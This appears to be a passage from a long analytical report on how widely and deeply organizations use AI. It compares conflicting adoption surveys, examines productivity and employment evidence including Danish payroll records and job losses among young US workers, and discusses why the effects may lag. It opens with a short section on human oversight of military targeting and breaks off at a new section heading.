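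Human oversight also takes time, and for lethal force Steckler would accept much of that delay. Machines may have to act alone against a missile heading for a city. But he argues that weighing the likely deaths of civilians is a moral decision, and that someone has to answer for it. During the Iran war, an airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers. The military is investigating, and Steckler does not attribute the strike to AI. But an investigation must establish who approved a target and on what information, which becomes harder if staff approve thousands of targets a day.

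Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't define "appropriate." *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

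Such rules can affect speed as much as the technology does. American pilots recall waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Commanders were working under stricter rules by then, though the aircraft were no worse.

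## How many organizations use AI, and how deeply?

A survey at the end of 2025 found that 18 percent of American businesses used AI, while another from a few weeks earlier found that 78 percent did. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the two with a household survey in which 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs.

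The 18 percent figure comes from the Census Bureau, and the 78 percent figure comes from the American part of the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues. In the same survey, 71 percent of firms in Britain, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia used AI, and the average across the four countries was 69 percent.

### Counting firms or counting workers

Large firms use AI more than small ones and, though few, employ most workers. The first three columns below are from Allen. The last column shows average use in the six Census surveys up to October 4, 2026, which the programmer Willison (2026) charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

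| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US workers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | About 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

These answers imply that about 23 percent of firms use AI. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the rate to about 34 percent, which is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

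The Census survey counts each firm once, while the American executive survey weights firms by employment, so its "78 percent of firms" means that firms using AI employ 78 percent of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment too, which raises the rate for the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 percent. That accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys, so most of the gap must come from what the surveys asked and who answered. Allen, however, thinks differences in sampling and in the unit being counted are probably the biggest cause.

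### What counts as use

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives which technologies their firm was using, from a list that included text generation, visual content, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Ticking any one of them counted as using AI. The Census Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question about whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks. An executive whose marketing staff make a few AI pictures each quarter could tick a box on the list and truthfully answer no to the Census Bureau.

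The figure also depends on how many technologies count as AI. Firms using any kind of AI employed 78 percent of American workers, while firms using large language models employed 54 percent. The other 24 points come from firms that used only other kinds of AI.

The surveys also differ in who answers them. Most respondents to the executive survey are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, who should know what their firm is doing. Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report that they use AI. In the Census survey, 10 to 11 percent of respondents say they don't know. Only about a tenth of the businesses the Bureau contacted over the winter responded. That still produced about 117,000 responses, but a large sample doesn't prevent bias if firms that use AI are more or less likely than others to reply.

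Some firms may use AI without realizing it. In the winter survey, workers used AI for their tasks at 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms reported using it in a business function. Staff sometimes start using AI before managers have decided to adopt it.

British figures differ just as much. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, which included interviews between March and May 2025, found that one in six businesses used AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' British panel, the figure was 61 percent for February to April of that year. Businesses in both surveys could buy the same AI products, so differences in model quality can't explain the nearly fourfold gap.

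Payment records don't depend on what survey respondents remember. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of businesses in the Ramp AI Index paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp provides company cards and payment software, and its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) summarizes the result as "more than half of all businesses," but firms that use Ramp may not be typical. The index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and it counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

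The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI. Nearly nine in ten respondents to its 2026 survey said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. Benaich reports that the survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36 percent of them at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. So many respondents from very large organizations would produce a high rate even without any bias from McKinsey's commercial interest.

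A forecast that "half of American firms will use AI by the end of 2026" could therefore be right or wrong depending on the survey. In September, at least half of Ramp's customers already used AI, while the Census rate was under 25 percent.

### One survey, three questions

Comparing a survey with its own earlier results removes many of these differences if the question stays the same, but the Census Bureau has changed its question twice.

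In September 2023, the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services." Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7 percent said yes at first and about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025, the Bureau changed the question to ask about use "in any of its business functions," and the rate jumped to about 18 percent, mainly because the old wording left out a good deal of office work, such as drafting emails.

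The change affected some industries much more than others. Allen's figures imply that the rate in manufacturing more than doubled, from about 5 to 12 percent, while the rate in professional services rose from about 23 to 33 percent. A factory that used AI only in its sales office should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so most manufacturers now counted as AI users may not be using AI in production.

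Under the broader question, the national rate rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied. For the survey ending May 3, Kent Applied lists 19.5 percent and the U.S. Census Bureau gave 19.8, so changes of a few tenths of a point mean little. The rise of 7.3 points in under eleven months is larger than the 3.9-point rise under the old question in the year to September 2025. As a percentage of the starting rate, though, the increase was smaller, at 42 percent compared with 68. Because the questions differ, neither comparison can show whether adoption has sped up.

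Short-term dips have also misled people. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use at the largest companies, those with at least 250 employees, seemed to be falling. Their rate had fallen from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. When Willison charted the data again in November 2026, the rate for these firms, under the broader question, had risen from about 30 percent in February to about 40 percent in October.

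The Bureau changed the wording again for the survey it began collecting on October 19, 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called AI, and gives new examples, including data analysis, coding, customer service and pricing. The rate was 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0 percent in the second.

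So far, the new name seems to have made little difference. But each business answers only once every twelve weeks, so different firms responded before and after the change. The unfamiliar term might also lead some firms to answer no while the longer list of examples prompts others to answer yes, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

The Bureau also asks whether firms expect to use AI within the next six months, and their answers have been fairly accurate. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent expected to, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. In the winter of 2025–26, expectations pointed to 22 percent, and the actual rate between May and July was 20.6 to 21.8 percent. But a firm can count as using AI by buying a subscription, and its plans to reorganize a department may be much less reliable.

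### Three functions or fewer

Most firms that use AI use it in only a small part of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census supplement asked about. Since 18 percent of American firms used AI at all, about 8 percent used it in four or more functions.

Adopters most often used AI in sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). They used it least in production, distribution and sourcing. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 percent reported using it to write or edit, about half to search for information and 47 percent to analyze documents. Two-thirds of users said AI helped people with their tasks without replacing any. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small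 number.

The number of functions in which an organization uses AI is a limited measure of how deeply it uses AI. A design studio with three employees may have only four functions, so using AI in three of them could affect most of its work. A bank that uses AI in ten functions might use it for only a few minutes a week in each.

Hours of use are a better measure of depth, though few surveys record them. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' use of AI varied widely but averaged 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

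| Executive's own use of AI per week | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% |
| More than 5 hours | 7% |

More than two-thirds of executives therefore used AI for an hour a week or less. The survey recorded only these ranges, so the average depends on the number of hours assigned to each. Assigning half an hour, three hours and seven and a half hours to the three groups of users gives an average of about 1.45 hours (0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.07 × 7.5). On those assumptions, the 7 percent of executives who used AI most account for more than a third of all the hours.

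The researchers also asked American employees, who reported a similar average of about 1.8 hours a week. Their answers are a useful check because a chief executive may rarely use AI at a company whose programmers use it all day. Use is also rising quickly. British executives went from an average of 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year, and by summer 2026 the average across seven countries had reached 2.1 hours.

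In the household survey that Allen cites, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12 percent had used it every day of the previous week. Daily use had grown by 32 percent in a year, about as fast as overall use, so daily users remained about the same share of all users.

Britain's Office for National Statistics gauges how deeply businesses use AI by counting the AI technologies each one uses. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) reports that, among businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in June 2026, and that adopters used 1.6 technologies on average. The low average suggests shallow use, but the count is a rough proxy for depth, because a firm could build one language model into every department and still report a single technology.

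*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, published in October 2026 by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers more aspects of depth, with separate topics for the share of staff using AI, the business areas that use it, frequency of use and spending. In the government's earlier survey, an average of 30 percent of staff used AI at firms that had adopted it.

### What usage and spending records add

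Suppliers of AI can measure their customers' use directly. *How Organizations Use AI* draws on records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that organizations buy and manage centrally. It measures use in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. Between June 2025 and March 2026, total output grew about sevenfold overall and almost fourfold among organizations that had joined by June 2025.

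By March, output was seven times its June 2025 level. Output among existing customers nearly quadrupled, which accounts for about half the increase, and new customers account for the rest. A survey that only counts adopters would have missed all the growth among existing customers, which is the best evidence that use can deepen quickly after an organization adopts AI.

It isn't clear how much more work the additional text represents. Newer models may give longer answers to the same question, which would increase the number of tokens without changing how people work. The records also leave out personal accounts and rival products. Everyone who wrote the study was an OpenAI employee or paid contractor. The American public companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and spent more on research and administration than those that hadn't, so their experience may not apply to smaller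 firms.

People in many kinds of jobs at these organizations used AI, but some used it much more than others. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior colleagues, and marketing staff sent more than executives. This is another reason to doubt that executives' own hours represent the whole firm. It also suggests that much of the growth came from individuals finding uses for a general tool, which can happen without managers redesigning anything.

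A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, also describes AI adoption as "broad but shallow" and reports low spending per employee. Subscriptions, services and similar expenses make up 65 percent of AI spending at smaller firms and 54 percent at those with more than 500 employees. A firm can cancel a subscription next month, but the complementary investments in the insurer's case, such as joining up records and rewriting payment rules, take years and are hard to undo.

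Agents could deepen AI use faster than chatbots that answer one question at a time. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026), which summarizes McKinsey's August survey, reports that fewer companies are only experimenting and more, especially large ones, are using agents in their operations. The trend is plausible, although McKinsey also advises companies on such projects. A company using agents may have one that resets passwords or several hundred that process orders, and only the second is likely to require much redesign.

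### Do 95 percent of AI pilots fail?

In August 2025, many news outlets reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report drew on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organizations and survey answers collected from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. None of these was a random sample of companies.

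The report followed two kinds of product through three stages.

| Share of organizations that had | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | AI tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The report's own numbers don't support the headline. The 95 percent includes everyone outside the bottom right-hand cell, even the 80 percent of organizations that had never piloted a task-specific tool and so couldn't have had a failed pilot of one. Of the 20 percent that had piloted one, a quarter succeeded (5 ÷ 20). For general chatbots, 80 percent of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded (40 ÷ 50).

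The standard for success was also demanding. A task-specific tool counted only if users or executives said it had produced a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day might not qualify, nor might a useful tool whose effect nobody had measured. The insurer that never checked how often its adjusters agree would struggle to show whether its tool had succeeded. Many of the pilots were also recent, and a two-year redesign can't produce a profit in its first six months.

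The sample was also small. If the 5 percent refers to the 52 organizations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even if the sample were random, three successes in 52 would be consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 16 percent. NANDA's researchers described their figures as directionally accurate, but most of the coverage left out that caution. They also recommended AI systems that remember and adapt, similar to those their own project promotes.

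The contrast between the two columns is more useful than the headline. Organizations put general chatbots into use far more often than tools that had to fit a particular process, much as the Census found AI more often in writing and marketing than in production. The report can't establish how large that difference was across the economy, and it describes products from the first half of 2025. Measuring how often pilots succeed would require a list of pilots made before the results were known and a definition of success that the companies had agreed on in advance.

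## Has AI changed what organizations produce or how many people they employ?

Even a successful pilot may hardly change a company's results. Suppose AI lets the insurer's adjusters do some tasks in 30 percent less time, those tasks take up a fifth of their hours, and half the adjusters use the system. The insurer then frees 3 percent of its adjusters' time (0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.03).

The insurer's 400 adjusters each work 40 hours a week, or 16,000 hours in total. The 200 who use the system each save 2.4 hours a week, about half an hour a day, which adds up to 480 hours. If each of them also spends an hour a week checking the system's drafts, the saving falls to 280 hours, the equivalent of seven full-time jobs. If adjusters make up a quarter of the insurer's staff, those 280 hours are less than half a percent of the company's total working time.

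### From saved time to output

Saved time raises output only if the company uses it, and an insurer can't settle more claims than its customers make. Cutting staff is also hard when the savings come in half-hour pieces. Even before subtracting the time spent checking the AI's work, the savings of 17 users equal one job, and somebody has to redistribute the files. If managers do nothing, the adjusters may read each file more carefully. Customers might appreciate that, but it won't appear in the company's accounts.

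Because the three factors multiply, the total can also grow quickly. If a system cut the time by 60 percent on tasks that take up half of adjusters' hours, and every adjuster used it, it would free 30 percent of their time. That is ten times the original saving, although no factor is more than two and a half times its original value. A small effect today is therefore weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

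Economists apply similar arithmetic to whole economies, multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on it. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both papers used the same formula to forecast total factor productivity (TFP) but got very different results because their inputs differed. Yotzov and colleagues list Acemoglu's forecast, a gain of at most 0.66 percent over ten years, alongside a 2023 forecast of 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16 percent over ten years. The 2023 forecast is for output per worker instead of TFP, but that difference could explain only a small part of the gap.

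### What executives report

In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of executives had seen no effect from AI on sales per employee, and more than 90 percent had seen no effect on employment. But on average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, with output 0.8 percent higher and employment 0.7 percent lower. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people, a cut of about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees, answering the same questions, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

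Executives know about projects that have not yet paid off, so their forecasts deserve some weight. But hardly any had seen a gain to base a forecast on, and American executives expected a much larger gain (2.25 percent) than the four-country average.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives in late 2025. The executives' answers about revenue and staff numbers implied that AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6 percent that year. When asked directly about output per worker, they gave higher estimates, averaging 1.7 percent at small firms and 2.1 percent at large ones.

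The researchers suggest that better quality and extra work take time to turn into revenue. Executives may also overestimate how much AI helps, as METR's programmers did in early 2025. The survey can't separate these explanations. Firms reported larger gains when they used AI to improve products or reach customers, while cutting labor costs had no reliable link to productivity.

The same executives expected AI to reduce total US employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs (confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000). Large firms expected to cut staff, while small firms expected to add a few. A total reduction of that size would be hard to detect in national statistics, which move by more for many other reasons.

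The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent said AI had increased employment and 2.6 percent said AI had reduced it. Two years later the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Among businesses where AI had replaced employees' tasks, however, the share that said it had replaced a large number rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent.

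Even a large productivity gain may not reduce employment. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Syverson explains that higher productivity lowers costs and prices, so customers buy more. Suppose a firm's output per worker rises 10 percent. If lower prices lead customers to buy 5 percent more, the firm needs about 4.5 percent fewer workers (1.05 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.955). If they buy 15 percent more, it needs about 4.5 percent more workers. Predicting job losses therefore also requires predicting how customers will respond to lower prices.

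### Pay and hours in Denmark

Government records of pay and hours don't depend on executives' opinions. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked these records, up to December 2024, to survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers had jobs in which AI chatbots could save time, such as accounting, software development and teaching. The researchers compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

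They found no effect on earnings or hours, with enough precision to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and paid for training. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), had ruled out effects above 1 percent and reported an average time saving of 3 percent.

In the 2026 version, 85 percent of users said they had moved the time they saved to other tasks. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI, such as reviewing its output or writing rules for its use. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on such new tasks, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Workers who used chatbots also changed occupations more often. Those who switched saw their earnings grow 12 points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of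 them to raise the average.

These records are strong evidence about pay and hours but poor evidence about output, because an accountant who finishes more work may not get a raise for it. The researchers also could not check whether workplaces that adopted chatbots produced or sold more, because the company accounts available to them stopped in 2022.

At least one employer saw large productivity gains from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents at a large software firm in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), which Yotzov and colleagues cite for these gains. Humlum and Vestergaard note that workers with less expertise benefit most in such experiments.

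The two studies are compatible. Support agents spend most of the day on one kind of task, while a teacher or an office clerk does many kinds. If two tools save the same percentage of time on the tasks they help with, one that helps all of a firm's staff with four-fifths of their hours frees eight times as much time as one that helps half the staff with a fifth of theirs. The customer support gain was also in only one department, whose work may be a small part of what a software company does.

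### Fewer jobs for young workers

The clearest sign of a change in employment is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups, ranked by how many tasks AI could help with.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 4 percent, compared with 6 percent across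 the whole sample.

The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Excluding technology firms and computer jobs does not eliminate the gap. But the gap shrinks after adjusting for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. The researchers describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

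Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive it. That counts against the simplest explanation, in which a company buys AI and stops hiring graduates. AI could still be a cause, because a firm might stop hiring juniors if it expects AI to do their work later, or if it loses business to a competitor that uses AI. The Danish records also end in 2024, and the American gap has widened since, so the cause of the decline in young workers' employment remains less certain than the decline itself.

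### Does AI explain faster US productivity growth?

American productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which covers businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
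| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Recent growth is faster than in the decade before the pandemic but close to the average since 1947. According to Syverson, growth was nearly 3 percent a year during the computer boom of 1995–2004.

Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI had begun to show up in these figures (quoted in Carrigan, 2026, *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*). Statisticians had just lowered their count of new jobs by about 403,000, while the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. He estimated that productivity rose about 2.7 percent that year, nearly double its earlier pace.

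The revision raised estimated output per worker by only about a quarter of a percent, because American employers have roughly 160 million people on their payrolls. It also can't show why firms needed fewer people. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) gives more specific support. It reports that output per worker grew rapidly and payrolls shrank in a few industries that use AI heavily.

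A firm can raise output per worker without any new technology. Suppose it keeps 100 people through a slump, although 95 could do the work. If five leave and aren't replaced, output per worker rises by about 5 percent. CSIS thinks this explains much of the national rise in output per worker. Growth in hours worked slowed sharply after 2022, while output grew at about its earlier pace. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 later slowed their hiring most. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted which industries would slow hiring most or which would become more productive by 2024.

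The timing also suggests that AI did not start the acceleration. Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, when companies were investing little in AI and ChatGPT had not been released. Americans were then starting businesses and changing jobs at unusually high rates, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also conclude that AI's effect has been small and that most of the pickup came before generative AI, though they expect large effects later.

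AI could have begun contributing to productivity growth since then. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth since before the pandemic with how widely its firms used AI in 2025. Sectors that used AI more tended to improve more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The link is more than twice as strong without retail, which uses little AI but became much more productive, although Syverson warns against dropping an inconvenient sector from such a small group. CSIS's industry data end in 2024, so both findings could be right if AI began contributing in 2025.

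The other dispute concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which has barely grown. Fortune (2026) reports that productivity per hour also grew faster than TFP in the mid-1990s, several years before the full benefits of the internet appeared. CSIS rejects the parallel because output growth rose to about 5 percent a year in the late 1990s, whereas recent gains in productivity per hour have come mainly from slower growth in hours worked.

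冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, interviewed economists who disagree about whether AI has raised productivity. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no AI effect and calculates that American total factor productivity fell in 2026. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He calculates that productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year. If it had continued to grow at its earlier rate of 1.5 percent, it would now be about 4 points lower. By his estimate, AI accounts for roughly an eighth of that difference.

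Half a point over more than six years is less than 0.1 points a year, which national statistics are too imprecise to detect. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth for the year to the third quarter at 2.1 percent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised it to 2.4 percent in its next release. That routine revision was more than three times as large as Furman's estimate of AI's yearly contribution. AI almost certainly didn't start the acceleration, and the national figures can't yet show whether AI is now adding a little.

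### A lag, a weak technology or a poor measure?

The measured effects may be small so far because organizations need more time to redesign their work, because AI was too limited when researchers gathered the data, or because surveys miss some of the changes. Each explanation leads to different expectations about future effects.

| Comparison | If redesign takes time | If AI was too limited | If surveys miss the effects |
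|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the same AI, some of which redesigned their work | Those that redesigned gain more, after a delay | All gain little | Gains appear in accounts but not in executives' answers |
| The same firms after a much better model arrives, without redesign | Little changes | Gains come quickly | Accounts improve before executives notice |
| New firms built around AI | They gain sooner than old firms | They gain little until models improve | They account for gains that surveys of existing firms leave out |

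In the Census survey, 64 percent of firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it, and only 15 percent had built new workflows. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report AI-related job cuts when they used AI in more functions and invested more in their operations. After accounting for both, employees' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. Firms that used AI in more functions also performed better commercially.

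These links are consistent with the idea that redesign matters, but successful firms may just have more money to spend on AI. The start-up experiment avoids that problem because the researchers randomly chose which founders would study reorganized companies. Those founders earned more revenue, but the result is less helpful for judging large companies.

The lag explanation doesn't cover firms that have bought subscriptions and changed nothing, because they have no redesign under way that could pay off later. It may also be impossible to test. Syverson notes that mismeasurement under the J-curve could hide gains from earlier technologies for more than a decade, and if supporters can always ask for another ten years, no result can count against them. To make the explanation testable, they would need to identify firms that have finished redesigning and say when those firms should be ahead.

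Weak technology probably explains much of the result for 2023 and 2024. The Danish records end before the first models that could complete long tasks on their own. Executives in the four-country survey looked back over three years that began around the launch of ChatGPT. Firms in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues also gave immature technology as one of their main reasons for not investing in AI. Even Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, bought company versions and trained their staff saw no effect on pay or hours. If slow redesign were the only obstacle, those workplaces should have been among the first to show some change, although two years may have been too short.

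Models have improved greatly since then, as their scores on the Remote Labor Index show. If weak models were the main obstacle, firms should start to see effects soon, including some that have reorganized very little. Data from 2024 are too old to show whether this is happening.

Surveys probably miss some effects, too. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed existing firms, so they could not count sales or jobs at companies founded since. An executive who never advertises a junior post may not count it as a job lost to AI. The smallest increase respondents could report in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues was 1 to 5 percent, so a firm with a gain of half a percent would probably have chosen "little to no change."

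But hidden gains are unlikely to explain everything. The Danish government records, like the surveys, show that pay and hours have not changed much. Executives may also have reasons to exaggerate the gains. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, where they are trying to impress investors.

Averages can also hide gains at some firms because losses at others offset them. Furman divides firms into a group that is losing productivity while it experiments, a majority that hardly uses AI, and perhaps 10 percent that have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If a tenth of firms gain 10 percent, a fifth lose 4 percent, and the rest see no change, the average gain is only 0.2 percent. Researchers would need to follow individual firms to see whether those losing productivity now gain later,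 as the lag explanation implies.

Extending the Danish study through 2026 and adding company accounts would be one of the most useful tests, because it would cover the same workplaces with much better models available. If output rose at most workplaces that used AI soon after better models arrived, the main obstacle would have been the limits of earlier models. If it rose only where managers had reorganized work, reorganizing would look more important. To be confident that reorganizing caused the increase, researchers would also need to give randomly chosen firms help with it, as in the start-up experiment, because managers tend to reorganize where they already expect AI to be worthwhile.

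## When does change come quickly, and is AI different?

To run electric motors, a factory first needed a supply of power, from its own generators or a utility, and then had to buy and install the motors. An AI company can release a model in the morning and have customers on several continents using it by the afternoon, because the customers already have computers and internet connections. This is one of several reasons to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies did.

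### Existing networks and ordinary language

Customers' spending on AI has grown faster than would be easy with physical machines. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or 15-fold over the two years. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing 8-fold a year.

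Easy delivery explains why people first try a tool better than it explains what they do next. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists, conducted in February and March. Chatbots and coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, both reach users over the internet, but more than 80 percent of respondents had tried chatbots in their research and only 20 percent had adopted coding agents.

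People can also give AI instructions in ordinary language, whereas earlier software often needed a programmer. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports on Codex, the company's coding agent. Since August 2025, the number of users who aren't developers has grown 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold within organizations. These multiples are hard to interpret without the starting numbers. If a company of 100,000 people went from 10 such users to 1,890, they would still be fewer than 2 percent of its staff. Vaughan (2026) reports 17.3 percent Codex adoption at organizations in June, measured over 28 days. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that weekly use since February grew 108-fold in legal departments but only 5-fold in engineering, probably because many engineers were already using it.

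Ordinary language makes it easier to give an AI agent instructions, but someone still has to know what to ask for. An insurance adjuster can tell an agent in one sentence to settle small water claims, but writing down the exceptions she applies without thinking could take her weeks.

### Workers who don't wait for their employers

Some workers buy AI for themselves. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in the United States. Of the 181 who answered a question about paying for AI subscriptions, which allowed more than one answer, 62 percent paid out of their own pockets and 23 percent had access through a department or university. These results are consistent with the Census Bureau's finding that workers used AI at more firms than had put it into a business function.

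A worker who starts using AI on her own skips the purchasing process and the trial. But she can change only the work she controls, such as how she drafts a letter, and not who approves a payment. If she keeps quiet about using AI, her employer can't redesign anything around it. These limits may partly explain why Danish workers who used chatbots every day saw no change in pay or hours.

### New firms with nothing to redesign

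A new firm can design its jobs around AI from the start, as some of the start-ups in the field experiment did. But to change an industry, it also has to take customers from established firms. Suppose a new home insurer starts with 0.1 percent of the market and doubles its share every year. It would need nine years to reach half the market (0.1 × 2⁹ ≈ 51 percent). If it grew 8-fold a year, as the leading AI companies combined have recently done, it would need three years (0.1 × 8³ ≈ 51 percent).

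Software firms can sometimes grow that fast, but an insurer needs a license, enough capital to pay its customers after a storm, and a record of past claims for setting prices. There is little industry-wide data on how quickly AI-based firms displace older ones, so the case for this mechanism relies mostly on examples of small companies and on reasoning. Established firms may also displace some of their competitors. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes a widening gap in how deeply companies with the same models use them.

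### AI that does the integration work

The boldest argument for short lags is that AI can do the work of fitting itself into an organization. OpenAI has seen a little of this among its own staff. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents became good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Among customers, OpenAI cites the airline Virgin Atlantic, whose engineers use Codex to rework old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks. This is also a demonstration, since the vendor chose the example, but reworking old code is the kind of task that has delayed many technology projects.

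The home insurer's imaginary timetable gives a rough idea of the time AI could save. It had 9 months for the product, 6 for the trial, 36 for the roll-out and redesign, and 12 for an effect to appear. Suppose AI speeds up the product stage tenfold, and does the same for half of the roll-out and redesign work, including tasks such as writing procedures and preparing training. The total falls from 63 months to about 39 (0.9 + 6 + 18 + 1.8 + 12 = 38.7).

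Most of the remaining time is spent waiting for people or events. A trial meant to cover storm damage has to last until a storm occurs. An AI system could draft new pay grades overnight, but the managers and adjusters would still have to agree on them.

### Inside the AI laboratories

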